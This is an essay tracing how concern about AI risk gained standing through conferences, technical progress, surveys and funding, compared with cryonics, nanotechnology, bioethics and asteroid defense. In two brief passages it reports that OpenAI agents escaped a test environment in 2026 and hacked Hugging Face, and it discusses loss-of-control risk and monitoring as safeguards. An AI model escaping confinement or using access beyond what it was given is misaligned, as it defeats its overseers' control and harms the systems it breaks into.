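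The result was the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The companies promised to build ways to shut down their systems, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

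CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was weak. It contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign it, nor did Google and Meta, which had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier.

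## Was it the conferences or the progress of AI that made the concern respectable?

In 2009, a panel of AI researchers proposed to reassure the public about superintelligence. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Between those dates, people worried about AI held meetings, neural networks began to work well, Nick Bostrom published a bestseller, celebrities said they were afraid, and rich donors paid for research. Any of these might have made the concern respectable, and each should have left different evidence.

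| Possible cause | What the record should show if it mattered most | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and networks | Opinions change after a meeting, mainly among participants and their contacts | Singularity Summits, 2006–2012; San Juan, January 2015; Asilomar, January 2017 |
| Progress in deep learning | Opinions change after a technical advance, even among people who never went to a meeting | Image recognition, 2012; OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, November 2022; GPT-4, March 2023 |
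| *Superintelligence* | Researchers take up the argument once they can read the book | 2014 |
| Famous endorsers | Less prominent people speak up after eminent ones do | Hawking and Musk, 2014; extinction statement, May 2023 |
| Money | Acceptance follows the grants | Thiel, 2006; Musk's grants, July 2015; Open Philanthropy's gift to Oxford, 2018 |

The effect of the Singularity Summits is the easiest to judge because they came first. Seven summits, with Thiel's money and some famous speakers, did little to change most AI researchers' minds. The book, the remarks by Hawking and Musk, the San Juan conference and the first large grants all came within about a year, so dates alone are not enough to separate their effects. Image recognition had improved about two years earlier, which makes it a plausible cause of everything that followed, but it could also have been just one of the conditions.

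### Selman on why his colleagues changed their minds

Bart Selman could compare the two meetings better than almost anyone, since he co-chaired the 2009 panel and helped to organise the 2015 San Juan conference. In his San Juan talk, he attributed the change in sentiment to a series of events, above all the arrival of working machine perception. For decades researchers had written programs that could plan, reason and search, assuming that something else would supply the programs with information about their surroundings, but nothing did. He gave the example of Stanley, a robot car from 2005 that he said drove around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, they could use many of these older techniques in the real world, which helps to explain why one advance made the whole field seem to speed up.

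Selman also pointed out that the experts had not expected this. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had abandoned them. The networks turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He counted their success as evidence for roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis".

His account explains why researchers came to expect human-level AI, but it explains less about why they began to work on safety. Selman told the conference that there was still "no consensus on what should be done". The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate risks and could physically contain their experiments, whereas AI researchers would find it hard to restrict technologies such as face recognition that already had many uses. He thought they might agree more easily on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program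 to monitor it.

Selman's "good fraction" of researchers is an impression rather than a count, and his audience probably welcomed the news. But he did not flatter them by crediting the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were both there.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, which became one of the field's main funders. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he first encountered the concern in 2007 and was troubled that so few people with relevant expertise seemed to share it. He guessed that the experts had strong reasons not to worry and didn't bother to argue with amateurs. One possible reason was that much of the danger might disappear if engineers built only tools, which give people information and leave the decisions to them, and not agents, which pursue goals by themselves.

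Karnofsky concluded that experts' silence about the danger of AI was not evidence of a good objection, because no academic field had the job of studying that danger. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received *Superintelligence* and heard reports from the San Juan conference.

His list of influences includes no technical results. The conference and the book mattered to him because they showed him what experts thought, which he could not have learned from a technical result such as a program that recognised cats. He calls his change of mind a major factor in his foundation's decision to work on AI risk.

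Karnofsky's recollection is limited evidence because he was writing twenty months after San Juan, did not rank his reasons, and mentioned "a variety of other fronts" that may have included technical ones. If Selman was right, the researchers whose views impressed Karnofsky had changed their minds because of advances in machine perception.

Karnofsky was persuaded before the money came, and Musk was already worried when he paid for the San Juan grants. Money therefore seems more to have turned interest into jobs than to have created the interest. The book's argument was not new. Bostrom had made part of it in 1998, and David Chalmers had set out a careful version of Good's argument in 2010, so the arguments alone cannot explain why so many more people were ready to listen in 2014.

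Famous supporters probably mattered more in 2023. The Center for AI Safety says it kept its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* short to help people voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found difficult. A junior researcher could speak more freely once Geoffrey Hinton had signed. But Good and Marvin Minsky were eminent too, and their warnings in 1965 and 1984 persuaded hardly anyone to research the problem.

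### What AI researchers said in surveys

If the conferences or the technology frightened AI researchers, surveys should show it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, is the closest thing to a baseline. The experts put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Two of the groups had attended specialist conferences on such subjects, so they were hardly typical.

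Katja Grace, who received one of the small grants after San Juan, has run a larger series of surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the first became the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. The surveys have therefore helped publicise the concern they measure.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed results. In October 2023, the researchers invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They described the survey vaguely so that it wouldn't attract only worried people, and offered participants $50. The table compares the answers with those from 2022 and 2016. The 2016 figures for extremely bad outcomes and safety research appear in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

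| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Want society to give safety research higher priority | Even chance of machines beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 48% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 69% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 70% | 2047 |

The typical estimate of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, did not change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of only 2 per cent in a separate survey from 2019, two years after the Asilomar conference. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two public letters of 2023 did not raise the typical estimate either, and the mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023.

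Nearly all of the growth in support for safety research came in the six years before ChatGPT, when the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved by only one year. This growth is hard to explain by technical progress alone and fits better with the workshops, research problems and jobs that followed San Juan. When researchers then began to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner, their support for safety research barely changed.

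This is the surveys' best evidence that the meetings mattered, but it is indirect. The surveys defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making algorithms easier to interpret, so someone worried about faulty medical software might also want more of it. The median respondent in 2023 had also worked in their area for only five years, so many had probably joined the field after the 2016 survey. These newcomers may have brought different views with them, without anybody changing their mind.

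Opinion on the intelligence explosion had probably shifted before 2016. In all three surveys, Grace asked about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent each time gave it a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly right. The 2009 panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though it had not assumed that such capable machines already existed.

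The exact percentages are unreliable. In 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median was 5 per cent. Another 661 estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome and so cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

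*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers. Models learn from what people write, so their answer is not independent evidence, but the survey suggests how ordinary asking about this risk has become.

Thomas Dietterich declined to take the 2023 survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He had served on the 2009 panel, attended the San Juan conference and won one of its grants. He is an example of a researcher who took up safety work without adopting the framework of the people who had promoted it.

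Many others may be like him. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that it asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and that the existential threat was not their main answer.

Audiences at meetings about AI can be much more worried than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the discussion began, people at a Harvard event put the risk at a median of around 50 per cent, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The two groups were asked slightly different questions and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

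### The change of mood in 2026

Researchers seem to have become more worried since 2023. In that year's survey, about 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

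Technical events are the most likely reason the concern became respectable. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories' reason was that the companies believed they could be close to automating that research. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The public has been especially alarmed since then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

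Paul Christiano had been thinking about the control of AI since before San Juan, so he did not need a meeting to introduce him to the subject. Yet Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

Collective statements still had a purpose. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it would help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate. People can be alarmed by the same event without knowing that their colleagues are alarmed too. The San Juan and Asilomar conferences had helped researchers learn that others shared their concerns, at a time when far fewer would discuss them openly.

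### Would ChatGPT have created the field anyway?

Progress in AI probably made researchers willing to listen, while the conferences gave them contacts, topics and a way to get grants.

Some kind of safety research would almost certainly exist even without the conferences. Films had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar decades earlier. Companies have a commercial reason to study how to control chatbots, because one that insults customers or explains how to build a bomb is hard to sell. Governments would also have wanted to test a product that so many people were using.

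Without the conferences, people responding to AI's progress would have had fewer specialists to call on. By one estimate, the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and they had organisations, research problems and a shared vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute could call for a pause in training more powerful systems within days of GPT-4's release. When the American government set up an institute to test AI, it could hire the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Without such specialists, the government would probably have relied more on experts in cybersecurity, statistics and machine ethics.

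The priorities would probably have been different too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations were both at 73 per cent. A field built on these answers would have worked mostly on what people do with AI. Until the summer of 2026, it might have paid little attention to machines that escape human control.

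Without the conferences, the field therefore seems more likely to have formed later, with less interest in superintelligence, than not to have formed at all. But this assumes that ChatGPT would still have appeared when it did, and it might not have. A Singularity Summit helped Demis Hassabis meet DeepMind's first investor. Musk later helped found OpenAI partly because Google had bought DeepMind. Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT more helpful.

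Large companies were already investing heavily in neural networks by the end of 2012, so they would have built something similar eventually. Still, the people who worried about AI may have made its dangers arrive sooner, along with the research on them. If so, the field's early start gave the world less extra time to prepare than it seems.

### Did accurate predictions earn the futurists their standing?

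A more flattering explanation is that people took the early worriers seriously because they turned out to be right. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a careers charity within effective altruism, checked 18 months of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

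AI researchers' forecasts were particularly inaccurate for mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even Todd, who had expected more progress than most people, had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

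Errors this large are a good reason to doubt experts who say that some ability is decades away. But the errors cannot explain how the concern became respectable, because the concern had already reached governments in 2023 and the forecasts Todd scored start in 2025. Those forecasts also came from today's forecasters, not the futurists of the 1990s.

The older futurists have a mixed record. Good's guess of 1978 and Yudkowsky's target of 2010 were both too early. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 looks much better now than it did for most of the time since he gave it. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu recalls checking in 2022 the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and finding both the predictions and the reasoning generally wrong.

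People who worry about AI can also overestimate how fast it will progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an approach to superintelligence over the following two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75 per cent. The scenario's forecast was too fast, but it was far closer than the researchers' forecasts for mathematics.

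All of these are forecasts of what AI can do, and people who agree on them can still disagree completely about the danger. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people this century. Kurzweil thought humans would merge with the machines, while Yudkowsky came to fear that the machines would kill everyone. Rapid progress makes both men look more perceptive, but it does not settle which of them is right about the danger.

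The speed of AI progress may still affect the danger. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts thought a deadly global catastrophe from AI was about five times more likely if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Optimists and pessimists both said that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI killed a tenth of the world's population. Someone who expected slow progress and now sees rapid progress therefore has a reason to worry more, though the fivefold difference is only a forecast.

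Researchers can test some parts of the warning without waiting for a catastrophe. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would struggle to keep a capable machine confined, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The escape makes his concern more credible, but it does not show how likely extinction is. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.1 per cent a year, so ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence against that risk.

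## How did other fields that began on the fringe fare?

Cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, bioethics and research on asteroid impacts all began with a few people whom the nearest established profession ignored, resented or laughed at. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology have stayed on the margins. Bioethics became a required subject in American medical schools, and NASA now has an office that watches for dangerous asteroids. The relative importance of meetings, money and outside events was different in these fields than in AI safety.

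Luke Muehlhauser covered all of these fields except asteroids in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, which expected to use his findings in funding AI safety. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety as the foundation saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories were available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the rest quickly, and he warns that his impressions of the rest are even more likely to be mistaken.

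He also knew how each story had ended. Anyone who starts out knowing that cryonics failed will find mistakes in how its founders behaved, and may not notice the same behaviour in a field that succeeded.

### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

In the early 1960s Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future doctors could revive them, in *The Prospect of Immortality*, a book for ordinary readers. Half a century later, companies such as Alcor had frozen only about 250 people. Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler's circle discussed the idea in California in the 1980s, so some of the people who later argued about superintelligence had seen firsthand how scientists treated cryonics.

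The established science nearest to cryonics is cryobiology, the study of what low temperatures do to living things. Muehlhauser thinks the cryonicists antagonised cryobiologists by seeking publicity before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive of the scientists whose help they needed. Cryobiologists resented that an unproven idea got more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the attention had brought the cryonicists a lot of money.

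The cryobiologists then shut the cryonicists out. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, whose account may be biased, they called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They changed their professional societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining. They passed over colleagues with ties to cryonics for promotion within the societies or asked them to resign. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate the cryonicists and close them down.

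This is unusually practical boundary work, but it may not explain much of the field's slow growth. Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about whether revival is possible could account for all of it. Nobody has ever revived a frozen person, and more tact would not have changed that. The cryobiologists also had good reason to keep their distance, since the companies were taking money for a service nobody had shown to work.

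### Drexler's nanotechnology and the argument with Smalley

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would bond atoms one at a time. He thought they could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. This led to the fear of "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes everything on Earth. Like Good's argument about intelligent machines, Drexler's involved both great promise and runaway disaster from a machine that nobody could yet build.

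Muehlhauser sees the same pattern as in cryonics, with chemists in the role of the cryobiologists. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gave a similar account in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), though he said he was no expert on the history. He thought futurist rhetoric had made catastrophic technology seem closer than it was, and that this had endangered the modest advances many scientists wanted to attempt. Many of these scientists avoided the subject because being linked with "speculation, dogmatism and alarm" could have damaged their careers.

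Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize. He argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time, because its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, making them too fat for the job and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that assemblers needed no such fingers, since living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Smalley replied that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

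*Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. The journalist Ed Regis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, called it a "public takedown" of Drexler. Smalley said molecular assembly was impossible and accused Drexler of terrorising the world with the idea of grey goo. These charges fit together awkwardly, since nobody needs to fear assemblers that can't exist. But a chemist hoping for public money had reason to make both, because Drexler's promises could disappoint the public and his warnings could frighten it.

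Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law that provided $3.7 billion for nanotechnology. Drexler's supporters had hoped the law would make his programme a national priority, but it set aside nothing for assemblers. Most of the money went to new materials and variations on ordinary chemistry.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, began under President Bill Clinton in 2000, not under Bush in 2003 as Muehlhauser writes. The law of December 2003 gave it a firmer legal basis and more money. The programme was about three years old when the letters appeared, and they came two days before Bush signed the law, too late to change its contents. The exchange was probably more a sign of Drexler's exclusion than its cause.

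There was also a technical reason to leave assemblers out. Marblestone pointed out that scientists in 2003 lacked the basic tools and knowledge to work towards them. He added that nobody had disproved the general idea, which seemed compatible with known physics. By 2014 researchers were making progress on some of the necessary techniques, such as building structures out of DNA, but mostly for other purposes and without an overall plan.

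Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology", and governments later spent billions on research under that name, but the money went to other people for other work. A fringe idea can become respectable this way, though its founder may not count it as success.

### How bioethicists took over a subject that doctors had neglected

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics but said little about it. Muehlhauser relies mainly on the historian Robert Baker, who argues that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its principles privately. Heart transplants and scandals over research on human subjects then raised ethical questions in public. In the Tuskegee study, for instance, government researchers had left black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Legislators and judges wanted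 advice, but the association had none to offer.

The theologians, philosophers and lawyers who developed bioethics met at first through conferences. There were so many that the historian Albert Jonsen calls the 1960s "the decade of conferences". Reviewing the papers from one of these meetings, the theologian James Gustafson wrote that conferences were important at that stage, but that the subject needed permanent centres with people to do "intensive and long-term work". Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the Georgetown institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

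Many doctors were furious. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission to study the ethics of new medical techniques. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him the commission would be an insult to American doctors. Barnard's old teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers could help, because "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best." Mondale kept reintroducing his proposal until it passed in 1973.

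The new centres had people ready when the government finally asked for help. A national commission on research with human subjects began work in 1974 and hired Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Georgetown institute, to write what became the Belmont Report, one of the field's founding documents. At the same time, he was writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with a colleague. Medical schools that began to teach the subject had few other textbooks to choose from, because doctors had not needed them before.

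Medical ethics courses spread quickly. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey of 102 required one. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, as did all 59 schools in a 2008 study. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. A survey published in 1983 found them in 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals, but two years later, after a presidential commission had recommended them, the figure was 60 per cent.

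Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he can't be sure. The funders paid for obvious things, such as research posts, workshops, a journal and a library, and in his view they were lucky that these had such a large effect. Elon Musk's 2015 gift to AI safety was about $10 million, the low end of Muehlhauser's estimate for bioethics, without adjusting for inflation.

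In Baker's comparison, European doctors faced the same new technology as American doctors, but their professional societies had kept their authority over medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no major part. This suggests that American bioethicists owed much of their success to the gap American doctors had left in medical ethics, and that the same spending would have achieved less in the Netherlands.

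Bioethicists also had an advantage over futurists, because everyone could see that heart transplants were real. The argument was about who should decide how to use them.

### Asteroids, from the giggle factor to a government office

Scientists warned about asteroids long before anyone acted. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger in 1941. In the late 1960s, a class of engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned how to stop the asteroid Icarus if it were heading for Earth. Their study "led nowhere", according to Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). Chapman is an astronomer who took part in many of the later events, so his history is well informed but not neutral.

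In June 1980 a group of NASA's outside advisers, at a retreat on Martha's Vineyard, suggested that the agency investigate the danger of asteroid impacts. The same year the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues published a paper on a layer of rock at Gubbio in Italy that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust. They concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had struck 65 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs and many other species.

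The first official workshop on the impact danger, held at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, came out of the advisers' retreat. Chapman knows of no evidence that the Alvarez paper, which people often treat as the start of the field, prompted the workshop. The participants included astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts. They worked out how the risk compared with other natural disasters and discussed how to find an approaching object and destroy it with nuclear explosives. They drafted a 90-page report, but the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish it and NASA never released it. The workshop's conclusions still stood years later, but hardly anybody outside planetary science heard about them until the end of the decade.

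Other scientists were reluctant to discuss a present-day danger. When Chapman and David Morrison, a planetary scientist at NASA, submitted a paper on it to a 1988 conference about mass extinctions, the organisers first rejected it because they worried it would distort a calm discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans of NASA recalling a "giggle factor" whenever anyone suggested looking for dangerous objects. People would laugh and ask when the last one had hit.

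Chapman and Morrison published a popular book on the asteroid hazard in 1989, the year an asteroid made headlines by passing fairly close to Earth. Chapman says that a technical article on the hazard did not appear in a refereed journal until about two years later. Muehlhauser thinks that seeking publicity before publishing technical work may have harmed cryonics and nanotechnology, but here it seems to have helped, because the publicity reached Congress. However, Chapman and Morrison already belonged to the scientific field whose support they needed, and Shoemaker had published estimates in 1983 of how often objects of each size strike the Earth.

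In 1990 a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to conduct two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on stopping them. Morrison chaired the group on finding them, which in 1992 published a report recommending six new telescopes. These would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. In 25 years the telescopes would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide, the size that could threaten civilisation.

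The workshop on stopping asteroids, held at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in early 1992, seriously harmed the cause. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, came with other scientists from the missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars", which had lost its main enemy when the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of their proposals dealt with small objects that, in Chapman's view, would burn up in the air. Teller wanted to practise by using a bomb on a real asteroid. The organisers kept journalists out, which made the journalists more suspicious, and a *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report. NASA printed few copies of either study. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for the search, but less than $500,000 was left by 1993.

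In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor also criticises the astronomers. She argues that their story of deadly threat and technological rescue drew them towards weapons scientists, and that their research helped to legitimise war in space. Chapman's history partly supports her. Astronomers and weapons scientists went on meeting in 1993 and 1994, and military officials helped to fund some of the telescopes. But Chapman also describes astronomers objecting loudly. Carl Sagan warned that a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it, and wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all. The two groups began to drift apart after 1994, and the programme Congress eventually got was mainly a telescope search.

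In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, as astronomers had expected for over a year. Benford, in *The Big Wham*, wrote that the impacts left blotches larger than worlds on the planet and resonated with the public. The collision gave a recent example to people who had asked when the last impact happened, and Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, credit it with much of the impetus for the programme they work on.

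Even so, funding came slowly. The chair of the 1992 survey group told Salon in 1997 that fewer people were searching than worked at a McDonald's. NASA started a formal programme in 1998, aiming to find 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects in ten years, but made do with refurbished telescopes. In 2000, *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* in the Los Angeles Times reported that the agency had been spending only about $2 million a year and that astronomers still complained of the giggle factor. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* later found that Congress had ordered the search but never voted new money for it.

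The search worked anyway. By 2002, astronomers had found more than half of the large objects, according to testimony to Congress published by SpaceRef. They reached the 90 per cent goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. In 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid as a test and succeeded in changing its orbit.

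By then planetary defense was respectable enough to survive a false alarm. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and at first gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Washingtonian's *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids* (2025) describes a possible collision path that included Bogotá and Mumbai, and an explosion about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Further observations showed that the asteroid posed no danger to Earth. Kendal and colleagues took the episode as a reason to prepare international agreements in advance.

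### How AI safety compares

The table sets the four cases beside AI safety.

| | Cryonics | Molecular nanotechnology | Bioethics | Asteroid impacts | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders' status** | Outsiders to cryobiology | An engineer outside mainstream chemistry | Theologians and philosophers, outsiders to medicine | Established planetary scientists | Futurists with no standing in AI research |
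| **First audience** | General public | General public | Scholars and doctors at conferences | Other scientists, then the public and Congress | Readers of mailing lists, then the public |
| **Nearest science** | Cryobiologists shut them out | Leading chemists rejected the idea | Doctors objected but had neglected the subject | Colleagues were wary and NASA was reluctant | AI researchers were sceptical, then many joined |
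| **Main early funders** | Philanthropists | Philanthropists | Foundations and a federal humanities agency | NASA, on a small budget | Wealthy donors |
| **Deciding event** | None | None in its favour; the 2003 law passed it over | Medical scandals, court cases and government commissions | The comet impacts on Jupiter in 1994 | Advances in AI from 2012 |
| **Outcome** | About 250 people frozen by the mid-2010s | Large budgets for other kinds of nanotechnology | Required courses and hospital committees | A search programme and a NASA office | A research field and state institutes |

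The Singularity Institute made much the same mistakes as the cryonicists. It courted the public before it had published much research, and it paid little attention to existing academic work. Muehlhauser was its director when it changed its approach, so he had acted on his diagnosis of these mistakes some years before he published it. That experience may have helped him recognise the same mistakes in the history of cryonics, or led him to read some of his own organisation's past into that history.

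AI researchers never shut out the futurists as thoroughly as cryobiologists had shut out the cryonicists. Even the sceptical 2009 panel asked for more research. The organisers of the San Juan conference then recruited leading AI researchers, who could soon apply for grants to work on safety in 2015. Muehlhauser thinks the cryonicists and Drexler's followers had failed to recruit leading scientists from their neighbouring fields. Chemists who took up Drexler's ideas in 2003 were still risking their careers.

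When governments began funding nanotechnology, they mostly funded ordinary chemistry and left out Drexler, the field's founder. AI safety also avoided this outcome, at least in part. Much of the work now called AI safety has little to do with superintelligence, so the people who first raised that concern could have been left out too. But Bostrom received the largest of the first grants after the San Juan conference, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano.

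Both successful fields benefited from outside events. Scandals and transplants made medical ethics urgent, and a comet showed that large impacts still happen. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology never had such an event. This fits Bart Selman's view that technical progress changed AI researchers' minds. But people in both successful fields had also prepared. The bioethicists had their centres before the commissions needed staff, and the asteroid researchers had a costed plan two years before the comet hit Jupiter. Meetings produced that plan and some of the bioethicists' early ideas, though the Snowmass meeting achieved little because nobody finished its report.

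There are only two successes and two failures here, so almost any difference between them will look like a cause. The successful founders mostly held academic posts already, and they asked for cheaper and more ordinary things than eternal life or machines that can build anything. But they may have succeeded simply because they were right about something others could check. A fairer test would follow many fringe concerns from the start, before anyone knew which would last.

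Asteroid research is also a poor guide to how AI safety might settle its central question. Astronomers can count craters and estimate that an object more than a kilometre wide strikes about once in 100,000 years, or a chance of one in a thousand per century. When they find an asteroid, they can usually calculate its path precisely enough to rule out a collision, so each discovery leaves less of the danger unknown. AI researchers have no similar record from which to estimate the risk, and no survey of existing systems could show that the next one will be safe.

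Carl Sagan's worry about asteroid deflection applies more directly to machine intelligence. He feared that a technology meant to protect people would create a new way to kill them. Similarly, several people who feared superintelligence later founded or financed companies that are trying to build it.

### Ideas that suit rich backers

Muehlhauser's most successful example is neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government. It began with a meeting of 26 scholars in 1938, when most governments were moving away from both. The economist Friedrich Hayek founded a society for neoliberal thinkers in 1947 and urged them to win over academics and journalists before politicians. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the dominant economists, the neoliberals had an alternative ready. By 1980, their view of economics was the leading one in Britain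 and the United States.

Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may have been that its policies benefit large businesses and wealthy people, who were unusually well placed to spread its ideas. He doubts that the same strategy would work as well for a movement without such backers.

Some ideas about AI risk do suit rich backers. The claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful helps companies raise money, and the claim that careful people should build it first gives them a reason to go faster. A demand to stop has no such appeal, and although the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, their companies did not observe the pause the Future of Life Institute had requested.

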